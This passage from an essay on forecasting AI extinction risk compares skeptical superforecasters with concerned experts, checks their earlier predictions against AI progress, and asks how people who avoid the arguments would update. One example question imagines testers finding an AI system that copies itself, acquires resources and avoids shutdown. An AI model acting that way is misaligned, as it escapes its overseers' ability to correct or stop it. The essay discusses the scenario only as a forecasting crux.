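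The skeptics said that a different kind of evidence would change their minds. One of the most useful questions the two groups found was whether testers would discover, by 2030, an AI system that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. To show how much a good question of this sort could matter, Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a skeptic who puts the risk at 1% and the chance of a "yes" at 20%. A "no" would lower this person's estimate to 0.4%, and a "yes" would raise it to 3.4%, which is still far below the concerned group's estimates.

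The skeptics could not have expected to move much further, because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and follows the rules of probability can see at most a 10% chance of ever being persuaded that it is above 1%. People with low estimates therefore tend to look stubborn even when they are willing to listen.

### What happened to the forecasts

These debates took place in 2022 and 2023, and some of the short-term predictions behind them can now be checked. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, published in September 2025, checks 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups had underestimated how fast AI would improve, the superforecasters more than the experts. Across four tests of AI ability, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts. In July 2025, an AI system reached the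 gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and the experts 8.6%.

This looks like a case of missing evidence. The skeptics' estimates were low partly because they expected slow progress, and events have moved faster than they expected. In the expert panel described in the first section, the median chance of an AI catastrophe was five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. Someone whose low estimate depended on expecting slow progress should have raised it by now.

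But the superforecasters' other reasons, such as the difficulty of killing everyone, do not depend on mathematics scores. Across all the questions that had resolved, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. The experts were less accurate on green technology, for example, where they were too optimistic about the cost of hydrogen. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between short-term accuracy and estimates of long-term risk, so there is little reason so far to prefer either group's figure for extinction.

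The institute now asks a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public to update their forecasts. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), it repeated for the first time a question from the summer of 2025 about how AI will affect society by 2040. Asking the same people again lets the institute follow how they respond to events, which no campaigner has selected for them.

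### People who agree to listen

None of these studies measured what happens to people who would refuse to hear the arguments. The Harvard audience came voluntarily, and the forecasters signed up for months of debate. People who take paid online surveys are less likely to have chosen the subject, but they can still close the page or skim. If avoidance keeps some people's estimates low, those people are the most likely to be missing from these studies.

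The absence of people who won't listen could bias the results in either direction. Many of them probably distrust the speaker, so an alarming argument should change their estimates less. In the last section's example, a reader who knew that a campaigner had picked out an alarming report raised their estimate from 20% to only 27%, rather than to 50%. A study of people who trust the source would greatly overstate the effect on such a reader. But someone who refuses to listen because they have heard only jokes about robots might be surprised by the arguments and change their estimate a lot.

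People who refuse to listen out of fear are the hardest to predict. They presumably think the danger might be real, so their estimates may not be especially low to begin with. But some people with clear signs of Huntington's disease saw no chance that they carried the gene, which suggests that fear and a very low estimate can go together. If frightened people had to listen, they might raise their estimates more than others would, because the arguments would confirm what they suspected. They might also forget what they had heard. In the Indian pollution experiment, people who saw the figure against their wishes were much less likely to recall it a few minutes later.

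Trippenbach and colleagues think that people who work on AI safety are unusual in being able to think about mortal danger and remain effective. Most of them became worried by hearing the arguments, and they may expect others to respond the same way. The forecasters' response shows that even willing, well-informed listeners with 80 hours to think the arguments over may not.
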